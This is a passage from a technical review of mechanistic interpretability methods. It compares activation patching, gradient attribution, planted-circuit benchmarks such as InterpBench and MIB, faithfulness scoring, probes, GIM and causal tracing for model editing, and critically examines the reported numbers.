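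Whole-activation patches also involve no search, since a sweep measures every layer and position. DAS adjusts a direction until it finds one that works, which makes accidental successes much more likely. Records for directions found by optimisation should therefore include the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. If the direction has a large effect and the whole activation has almost none, the direction can change the answer, but this is weak evidence that the model normally uses it.

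Replacing a layer's whole activation can also miss signals in that layer. If the layer contains two signals that cancel, the replacement changes both, and the measured effect is close to zero.

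## Does agreement with patching show that a method has found the mechanism?

A method could reproduce every patching effect in a dataset and still miss part of the circuit, because backup heads and cancelling signals hide the effects of some components when they are patched one at a time. Only a model with a planted circuit can show how often this happens. Wang and colleagues relied on patching to find their circuit in GPT-2 small, so a second method that agrees with patching will tend to agree with their circuit, even if that circuit is incomplete.

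### Planting a circuit

Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles small programs written in RASP into transformers. RASP is a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. One such program outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a x c", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. An MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. Because Tracr sets the weights to do this, we know the circuit without running any experiment.

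However, Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero. A circuit-finding method could do well just by picking whatever isn't zero, a strategy that would be useless in a real language model.

InterpBench keeps the known circuits but trains new weights to follow them. First, Gupta and colleagues pair each component of the Tracr model with a component in the same layer of a new, larger transformer. Besides the usual penalty for wrong outputs, training then uses two kinds of patch:

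1. Patch a paired component in both models, using the same two inputs. Penalise the new model if its output differs from the Tracr model's.
2. Patch a component of the new model that has no partner. Penalise the new model if its output changes at all.

The second patch is their addition to an older training method. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the paired component holds 3x. The new model might also compute x in one spare component and −x in another, which cancel. Patching the paired component from an input of 4 into a run on 1 gives 14 in both models, so the first check passes. But patching the spare component that holds x gives 8 instead of 5, which the second check penalises.

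Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they passed both checks on all the validation data. Spare components can still add a value to the output, as long as that value is the same for all the inputs used for the task.

### Scoring a method against the known circuit

Most methods rank connections by giving each one a score. MIB evaluates this ranking with AUROC, which here is the chance that a real connection scores higher than a false one. Suppose a model has three real connections, which a method scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three false ones, which it scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine pairs of a real and a false connection, the real one scores higher in six, so the AUROC is 6/9 ≈ 0.67. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

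The AUROC can change depending on how the ranking treats the sign of an effect. If the connection with the score of 0.9 suppresses the correct answer, its effect is −0.9. Ranking the connections by effect size leaves the AUROC at 0.67, but ranking the same measurements by signed effect moves this connection to the bottom and cuts the AUROC to 3/9 = 0.33.

Mueller and colleagues compared methods on the one InterpBench model in MIB. Attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.81, and a set of random scores got 0.44. Exact patching of each connection scored 0.28, worse than random.

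Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why exact patching can score lower than other methods. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time. Neither reason easily explains a score of 0.28, when a random ranking would score about 0.5. Using too few examples would add noise and pull the score towards 0.5. Testing connections one at a time is a real limitation, but plain attribution patching estimates the same individual effects and scored 0.73. A difference in how the rankings treat negative effects would explain the result better, since reversing a ranking turns 0.28 into 0.72. The low score is therefore weak evidence that exact patching fails to find real connections.

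Gupta and colleagues also tested methods on planted circuits, where ACDC, which uses exact patches, did well. ACDC removes connections one at a time, leaving earlier removals in place, and checks whether the output barely changes. Across 16 models, it beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Integrated gradients were competitive with ACDC, while plain attribution patching did poorly. Leaving earlier removals in place can help ACDC find backups that single patches miss.

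### Scoring circuits without an answer key

In natural models, researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour survives when counterfactual activations replace everything outside the circuit. MIB calculates it from the logit difference m:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

If the full model has a logit difference of +4 and replacing everything gives −4, a circuit that reaches +2 has a faithfulness of 6/8 = 0.75. A circuit that leaves out suppressing heads might reach +6, which gives 1.25.

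Faithfulness depends on the circuit's size, so MIB tests circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, and combines the results into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, the CPR is 1 and the CMD is 0.5.

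These are the scores for sentences with two names, such as Mary and John, next to the scores on the planted circuit. Most of these scores come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 small, CMD | GPT-2 small, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | – | 0.72 | – |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | – | 2.30 | – | 1.21 |
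| Gradient, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Gradient, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |

Exact patching has the highest CPR in GPT-2 small, but integrated gradients have a higher CPR in Qwen. So measuring each effect exactly does not guarantee the best circuit, even by a score based on patching.

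The gradient methods also rank differently on the planted circuit than on the natural models. Using average activations gives the second-best AUROC on the planted circuit but by far the worst CMD of the four gradient methods in GPT-2 small. Because there is only one planted model, this disagreement could be specific to that model.

The CPR and CMD in the same row of the table must come from different circuits. If circuits had an average faithfulness (CPR) of 1.85, their average distance from 1 (CMD) would be at least 0.85, but the table gives 0.03. The CPR circuits probably contain the connections with the most positive effects, while the CMD circuits contain those with the largest effects of either sign. A CPR of 2.30 then means that the circuits separate the two names more than twice as strongly as the model does, probably because they leave out the heads that work against the correct name.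 Those heads are part of how GPT-2 small does the task, so a high CPR is weak evidence that a method has found the whole mechanism. The shared-task report recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm.

Three teams entered eight methods in the competition's circuit track. One entry averaged the scores of four methods and raised the CPR in GPT-2 small to 2.43. Another recalculated gradient scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. Its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where plain gradients had 0.09. An entry that scored whole paths through the network had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen. The report gives no planted-circuit score for any of these entries, so it doesn't show whether the gains came from recovering more of the real circuit.

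### Different circuits with the same score

More than one circuit can be perfectly faithful to the same model. In the example with two redundant heads, each head carries "Paris" to the final position, so a circuit that contains only one of them, whichever it is, still answers "France". These two circuits are equally large and fully faithful, but each leaves out a head that the model uses.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites several studies of this problem. One, by Méloux and colleagues (2025), examines circuits that preserve a behaviour equally well. In another, Chen and colleagues (2026) penalised overlap between circuits during the search and found very different faithful circuits for the same task.

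The problem also appears in models with planted circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran integrated gradients 30 times on each of ten InterpBench tasks, always asking for a circuit as large as the planted one. On each of six tasks, the 30 runs produced 30 different circuits, which on average gave the same answer as the full model on 100% of test prompts. On five of those six tasks, the planted circuit matched the full model slightly less often, on 97.8% to 99.9% of prompts. Choosing the circuit that best matched the full model on those five tasks would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one.

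The 30 circuits may differ mostly in connections that do nothing. When Geng and colleagues converted the planted circuits for their test, they kept every outgoing connection of each component, whether or not it was needed. So these numbers show that behaviour can't identify the exact set of connections, but not that the circuits compute the answer in 30 different ways.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

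Geng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether faithfulness scores identify the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size for the same task and scored each one twice. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's on 100 prompts. The second score was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts when activations from unrelated prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. For one task, the second score was instead the share of valid answers. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second score.

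These are the misranking rates for circuits found by four automatic methods, depending on what replaced the rest of the model in the faithfulness test:

| Replacement | Pretrained language models | Planted circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The first row makes the problem look more serious than it is. When faithfulness chose the worse circuit in a pretrained model, that circuit was worse by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. With 100 test prompts, many of these pairs were probably close to a tie. The two scores also measure slightly different things, because a tiny change in probabilities can change an answer, while a large one may not.

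Some mistakes were serious, though. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping some components or connections in published circuits for others. When they replaced activations with those from another prompt, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings among these circuits (12%) meant a loss of at least 5 points. When they replaced activations with zeros, 10,607 of the 16,234 misrankings (65%) did.

Replacing activations with zeros can be especially misleading in planted models. On one InterpBench task, the misranking rate among edited circuits was 70.1% with zeros, compared with 1.2% with activations from another prompt. This may be because the spare components in these models add a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Zeros remove this constant, while activations from another prompt preserve it.

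Geng and colleagues attribute most of the problem to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still compute normally, but they receive inputs that would never occur in the intact model. To test this, they restored some of the original signals outside both circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, on new prompts as well. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the receiving components' inputs was enough.

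The 96% result is good evidence that the replaced signals can decide the ranking. But it overstates how easily a restoration fixes the ranking, because the search tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair. It would also help to know how often the same search reverses an initially correct ranking.

A single patch leaves backup components in place, while a faithfulness test replaces almost the whole model, which can disturb the components it is supposed to isolate. Because these weaknesses are opposite, agreement between the two is better evidence than either alone, although both can still miss redundant components that the circuit doesn't need.

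### Is the circuit specific to the task?

A circuit can be necessary for a task without explaining it, because some components are necessary for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks, including addition, names and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of components. A task's circuit was the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They set these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

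They did this with integrated gradients and with RelP, once for whole attention heads and MLPs and once for single MLP neurons. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's is.

| Components | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
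| Heads and MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are stable from prompt to prompt, but removing the circuit for science questions damages addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. In Llama-3.2-3B, integrated gradients put the same 17 components in all six circuits, and 14 of those components were whole MLPs. A patching effect for a whole MLP can therefore be large and correctly measured but reveal little about the task. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few recur across prompts.

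The addition circuit was an exception. Ablating the components that belonged only to that circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so some circuits do contain parts that mostly serve one task.

Li and Subramani also found that integrated gradients and RelP produce different circuits for the same task. The overlap, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, was only 0.23. Two circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 when both came from integrated gradients, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

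Both methods estimate patching effects, but on the same prompt their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36. If both estimates were accurate, they would produce nearly the same ranking, so at least one method must estimate patching poorly in these models. This disagreement is therefore not another case of several valid circuits. Exact patches on a sample of heads would show which method is inaccurate.

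The measured overlap between two circuits can depend on how ties are broken. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared the ten attention heads with the most connections in a normal model's circuit with the top ten from a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the code broke ties by choosing the head listed first. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head on average.

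The low figure doesn't show that the two models work differently either, because there is no particular reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in separately trained models.

Sheng and Fu also repeated the search on a single model and compared groups of connections. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly higher than the 0.75 to 0.77 for random circuits of the same size. An overlap score therefore needs a random baseline and a stated rule for ties.

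### Are planted circuits too artificial?

Gupta and colleagues respond to the objection that planted circuits are artificial by arguing that InterpBench models are much more realistic than Tracr models. The weights of InterpBench models have a distribution much closer to that of normally trained transformers. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the researchers also removed the components that ACDC rejected at a range of thresholds. The accuracy of the InterpBench models followed that of normally trained models more closely than the accuracy of the Tracr models did.

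However, the normally trained transformers in this comparison were small models that had learned the same toy tasks, not language models. InterpBench's training method also discourages redundancy, one of the main difficulties of real models. If a second head kept the answer at "France" after the first was patched, the output would no longer match the Tracr model's, and training would penalise the mismatch. Planted circuits should therefore contain less redundancy than natural ones. Geng and colleagues found lower misranking rates for planted circuits, which is consistent with this, although their two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

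For these reasons, a method's failure on a planted circuit is more informative than its success. This matters even more for *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, which trains a neural network on InterpBench and extra Tracr-style cases to find circuits in new models. The network could learn patterns specific to planted circuits along with any that apply more generally.

Some newer testbeds are closer to real language models, but their ground truth covers less. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons but keeps only the 8 highest activations at each position. The layer's MLP output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, so researchers can check whether a method recovers them.

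A sparse autoencoder closely matched the output of one layer without finding the units that produced it. Its reconstruction error was only 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest one it found was 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

Only the set of neurons is known, not the circuit for any sentence. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that kept 95% of the model's probability for "eat". But they found these neurons by ablation and judged them by faithfulness, so all the doubts about natural circuits apply here too.

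Exhaustive patching would at least be practical in this model. At most 16 neurons per layer and position can differ between two runs, so testing them all on a ten-token prompt takes no more than 800 patches (16 neurons × 5 layers × 10 positions). Researchers could compare any gradient estimate with the full set of measured effects, and could also patch many pairs of neurons.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted decision rules in a larger model. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no from ten facts, such as whether logging is on. Each copy follows its own rule based on one to four of the facts. GPT-5.1 tried to work out the rule from ten inputs, the model's answers to them, and the output of one interpretability tool. GPT-4.1 then applied GPT-5.1's proposed rule to new inputs.

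These are the results for models that had not been trained to explain their answers:

| What GPT-5.1 received besides the ten examples | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% |
| RelP scores | 79.7% |
| Gradient scores | 77.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% |
| A traced circuit | 73.3% |

Only the interpretability methods most closely related to patching clearly helped, and the gain was small. A simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 77.1% without using the model's internals.

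The advantage was clearer for identifying which facts the rule used. GPT-5.1's F1 score was 78.4 with RelP and 61.6 with the examples alone. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% for gradients and at most 2% for the other tools they analysed. But in this test, the gradient methods scored words in the prompt, and nobody knows which heads and neurons carry out the rule after fine-tuning. *Pando* can therefore show that a method finds the inputs that matter, but not that it finds the mechanism that uses them.

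## Which attribution methods can patching not judge?

The gradient methods that did well in *Pando* scored words in the prompt. Patching effects from a middle layer couldn't have been used to check those scores, because at that layer the activation at one word's position may hold information from several other words. A researcher can count a disagreement with a patching record as an error only if the method was meant to estimate the same thing that patching measured.

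| Method | What it measures | Does a mismatch with a patching effect count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | The effect of replacing one activation | Yes |
| Explainer trained on patching records | The outcome of a patch, in words | Yes |
| Direct logit attribution | What a component itself adds to the logits | Only if the patch holds all later components fixed |
| Probe | Whether an activation contains some information | No |
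| Input attribution | How much each word of the prompt matters | Only before the first layer, for the word that was changed |
| GIM | The joint effect of parts that interact | Only if the patch changes those parts together |
| Search for a causal variable | Which part of an activation stores a particular quantity | Only if the patch changes that quantity alone |

### Direct and total effects

The residual stream after the last layer is the sum of the components' outputs. Direct logit attribution calculates how much one component's term in that sum contributes to the logit difference. Patching measures the component's total effect, which also includes the effects of later components responding to it.

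Suppose an early head copies "Paris" to the final position. The head directly adds 0.1 to the logit difference, and a later MLP uses the copied information to add another 3. With "Rome", the two contributions are −0.1 and −3. Patching the head changes the logit difference by 6.2, which is the correct value for its total effect, while 0.2 is the correct value for its direct effect.

To check the 0.2, a researcher can patch the head while holding every later component at its original value. The final normalisation also has to stay fixed, because it can let a component affect an answer's score even if the component wrote nothing in that answer's direction. If the final residual stream is (3, 4), where the first number represents "France" and the second something unrelated, rescaling it to length 1 gives "France" a score of 3/5 = 0.6. Removing the 4 leaves (3, 0) and raises the score to 1, although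 direct logit attribution would give the component that wrote the 4 a score of zero for "France".

Mueller and colleagues call the quantity that patching measures an indirect effect because it is the part of the *prompt's* effect that passes through the component, but it is still the total effect of the component.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations, such as the option letters in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Its accuracy shows that the information is present, whether or not the model uses it.

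Suppose a probe can decode from the activation at "Paris" that the city is in Europe. The Paris and Rome pair can't test whether the model uses this information, because both cities are in Europe. Replacing "Paris" with "Cairo" changes the continent but also the country, so a large patching effect wouldn't show that the model had used the continent.

A more useful experiment patches only the direction that the probe reads. If the model still answers "France", that is evidence that it doesn't use the continent to name the country. The continent could still be encoded there, and the model might use it for another question. A linear probe can also fail where patching has a large effect, because the model encodes the information in a form that the probe can't read.

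### Input attributions

Input attribution methods score each word of the prompt. The comparable patch is made before the first layer, where replacing the activation at "Paris" is equivalent to replacing the word. This patch can only test the score of the word that differs between the two prompts. The Paris and Rome prompts both contain "capital", so patching there has an effect of exactly 0, even though deleting the word could easily change the answer.

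Edits to the prompt are a better test. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures based on such edits. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's prediction weakens without the highest-scoring words, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far it weakens when only those words remain, so lower is better. On yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2 2B, the paper's method, GIM, scored 0.59 for comprehensiveness and 0.03 for sufficiency. Integrated gradients scored 0.51 and 0.11, and multiplying each word's encoding by its gradient scored 0.09 and 0.60.

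The method's scores also depend on what it compares each word with. GIM used the encoding of a space, so its score for "Paris" reflects the difference between "Paris" and a space. A patch from the Rome prompt compares "Paris" with "Rome" instead, so the two results could reasonably differ.

### GIM and effects that appear only together

GIM can also score the connections inside a model, where it conflicts with patching. Edin and colleagues designed it to account for a kind of backup inside a single attention head. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two positions that each supply the value 1, and ignores a third position that supplies 0. Its output is 1. If a patch removes the first position's match score, the head moves that attention to the second position and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the patch removes both scores.

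Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It makes the gradient for each match score close to zero, and exact patching of one score at a time shows no effect either. GIM therefore recalculates the attention weights during the backward pass as if the head had spread its attention more evenly. This gives more weight to positions with different values, so the gradient no longer cancels. The resulting score is meant to approximate the effect of changing several match scores together.

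GIM also treats the scale in each normalisation step as a constant, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, let a query be 4x and a key be 5x, so their product is 20x². Changing x from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180. The gradient estimate is 360, and halving it gives exactly 180, but only because the new value of x is 0. If x changes from 3 to 1 instead, the product falls by 160 and the halved estimate is 120, which is closer than the original estimate of 240 but not exact.

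Zhang and Wang tested GIM against exact patches of single attention heads and found it significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. These are some of the errors on the five most important heads:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07% | 54.71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 30.56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 71.35% |
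| GPT-2 small, years | 44.06% | 41.35% |

On facts in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching identified 46.2% of the top five heads and GIM identified 24.4%. GIM had the lower error in the smaller Pythia-410M test described earlier, but that error was a median over all heads.

When Zhang and Wang averaged the scores over prompts and compared rankings, GIM and attribution patching had identical results to three decimal places on all four ranking measures, both for facts in Gemma-2-2B and for names in Pythia-410M. This is hard to reconcile with the two methods' very different overlaps on individual prompts, so the table may contain a mistake and needs checking.

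GIM did much better in Edin and colleagues' own tests on MIB, where its average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients over inputs and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. On the names task in GPT-2 small, where GIM's error on single heads was three times that of attribution patching, its CPR was 2.24, close to the 2.30 from exact patching of each connection. On CMD, GIM was only about level with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at separating helpful connections from harmful ones, which raises CPR but doesn't affect CMD. The CMD result is more relevant for explaining the whole mechanism.

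Zhang and Wang accept that their result doesn't invalidate GIM for finding circuits. The result does count against using GIM to fill gaps in a dataset of single patches or to choose which heads to patch.

Patching can still judge GIM if each patch changes the interacting scores together. In Llama-3.2 1B, Edin and colleagues removed the two largest match scores together in cases that looked like self-repair, and the effect was consistently larger than the sum of the two separate effects. GIM's adjusted gradient matched this joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. They concede that GIM assumes every change affects all the interacting scores at once, which isn't always true. If a patch changes only one score, the correct answer is the small effect of changing that score alone.

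### What an activation stores

A large patching effect shows that an activation held something the output depended on, but the size of the effect doesn't show what that was. For example, four heads in GPT-2 small steer the model away from the repeated name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. When Mueller and colleagues labeled each whole head as storing either the name or its place in the sentence, the best fit had three heads storing the place and one storing the name. If the two prompts differ in both, patching either kind of head could have the same effect.

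MIB includes a separate test for claims about what an activation stores. It compares the model with a simple algorithm whose steps are known. To add 17 and 25, the algorithm adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1 to the tens. To add 30 and 47, it carries 0. Replacing only the first problem's carry with this 0 changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32.

The answer to the second problem is 77, so pushing the model towards that answer would not produce 32. A patching record that saved only the logits for 42 and 77 would not show the result. MIB's score is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the patched model gives the same answer as the patched algorithm.

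The multiple-choice tasks work similarly. Suppose the correct option is fourth and labelled D in the original prompt, but second and labelled F in the counterfactual. Copying only the position from the counterfactual should make the model answer "B", the second label in the original prompt, while copying only the letter should make it answer "F".

Mueller and colleagues tried replacing the whole activation and several smaller parts of it. DAS learned directions from examples of the expected answers. Another method learned which entries of the activation vector to replace, and the same selection method also chose among the features of a sparse autoencoder. These are the scores at the best layer, with place and letter measured on the questions about colours:

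| What the patch replaces | Place, Gemma-2 | Place, Llama-3.1 | Letter, Gemma-2 | Letter, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 77 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 35 | 45 |
| Directions found by DAS | 93 | 91 | 97 | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Selected entries of the vector | 84 | 73 | 99 | 100 | 43 | 58 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 65 | 65 | 90 | 99 | 44 | 55 |

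Replacing the whole activation transfers the letter but does not transfer the place cleanly, probably because the replacement also carries over other information. DAS does much better on the place, scoring 28 points higher than the autoencoder features in Gemma-2 and 26 points higher in Llama-3.1.

That comparison favours DAS, which could fit its directions to the task, while the autoencoder's features were already fixed. The entries of the vector are a fairer comparison for the features because they were also fixed and were selected by the same method. They scored higher than the features in every column except the carry in Gemma-2, where they scored one point lower. For these quantities, the autoencoder therefore gave no clear benefit over the raw activation. The earlier doubts about optimised directions also apply to the high DAS scores.

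No method found the carry convincingly. Mueller and colleagues describe the results as chance for Gemma-2 and as faint signs of success for Llama-3.1. Gemma-2's digit-by-digit tokens may explain part of the difference. Low scores can't show whether the models don't use a carry at all or store it in a form that none of these methods can isolate.

### Where to edit a fact

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Rome. Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME and used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Intuitively, the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

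*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layers to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The study compared each layer's tracing effect for a fact with how far an edit at that layer raised the probability of a new, false answer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

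High success rates can't fully explain why tracing accounted for so little of the variation in editing success. ROME's success did vary little, averaging 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

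Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. If so, an edit could work at many layers, even if the original fact came from only a few of them. They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, so the low correlation doesn't show that tracing was wrong about where GPT-J carries the fact. It also means that a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was.

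Later results are mixed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared ways of choosing which weights to change when editing facts about athletes. It reports that edits guided by causal tracing cut accuracy on the old facts to 0%, but the change didn't carry over completely to multiple-choice questions. Only edits to components that the researchers had selected by hand carried over completely, and only those edits minimized damage to the model's other abilities. On facts from CounterFact, how the weights were chosen made little difference to general ability.

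Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit (rank correlation 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had declined. Disabling groups of MLPs gave nearly the same ranking as tracing in both models, so Dream's low correlation probably isn't due to a fault in the tracing.

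The 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing could predict how well an edit would work for each fact. Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, using overlapping groups of layers. Averages can match well even if tracing is useless for deciding where to edit a particular fact. Park and Jo chose their own editing layers by trying them.

### Checking attributed tokens in reasoning models

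*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026) shows how patching can test an attribution even when patching and the attribution measure different things. It examines how a user's opinion affects two reasoning models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models read accounts of real disputes and judged whether each account's author was in the wrong. In one version of each prompt, the user added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

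The added sentence lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%. A search of 500 responses from each model found explicit acknowledgement of the sentence in 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's.

To locate the opinion's influence, the researchers kept each response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the opinion in the prompt. They then trained a small network, the edit module, to change the residual stream at a middle layer so that the probabilities under one prompt matched those under the other. They used integrated gradients to score how much the edit at each token contributed to the match.

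These scores describe the edit module, not the original model. The researchers checked the scores by removing individual edits from each response, five with high scores and five chosen at random. The median rank correlation between an edit's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 when using only the edit's size.

Many of the highest-scoring tokens were spaces, line breaks, punctuation or words in the question. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indents scored in the top 5% of tokens in their response. An indent has almost no meaning as a word, but the model can still store information at its position, so a position's score shouldn't be read as a score for the word there.

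The researchers then patched the original models, replacing the activations at the question, at these filler tokens, or at both with activations from the other prompt. Recovery is the percentage by which the patch reduced the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Patching only the filler tokens gave 11.4% recovery in Gemma, and patching only the question gave 11.3% in DeepSeek. Patching both gave 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Across these tests, recovery was about 2.3 to 8.1 times as high as from patching the same number of random tokens.

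This is good evidence that the chosen positions carry more of the opinion's influence than typical positions do, but it doesn't show that they carry most of it. The study calls the result "substantial", which is generous. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the probabilities, so a patch that moved every prediction a tenth of the way to its target would leave about 0.9² = 81% of the divergence and count as 19% recovery. That 19% could also come from a nearly complete change at a few points in the response and none elsewhere.

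The unpatched positions still held information from the original prompt that later layers could read, so the remaining 81% to 84% doesn't have to follow a separate route either. If several positions carry the same information, patching only some of them will understate their importance, as it does with backup heads.

The random control is also rather easy to beat. The question directly follows the user's opinion, so its tokens are the first that can pick up that opinion, and a researcher might have guessed that they mattered without any attribution. The filler result would be harder to guess. However, the patches tested whole categories of tokens that the researchers had picked after looking at the scores, so they didn't test whether any particular token's score was right. Patching the highest-scoring indents in a response, and then an equal number of the lowest-scoring ones, would test that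 directly.
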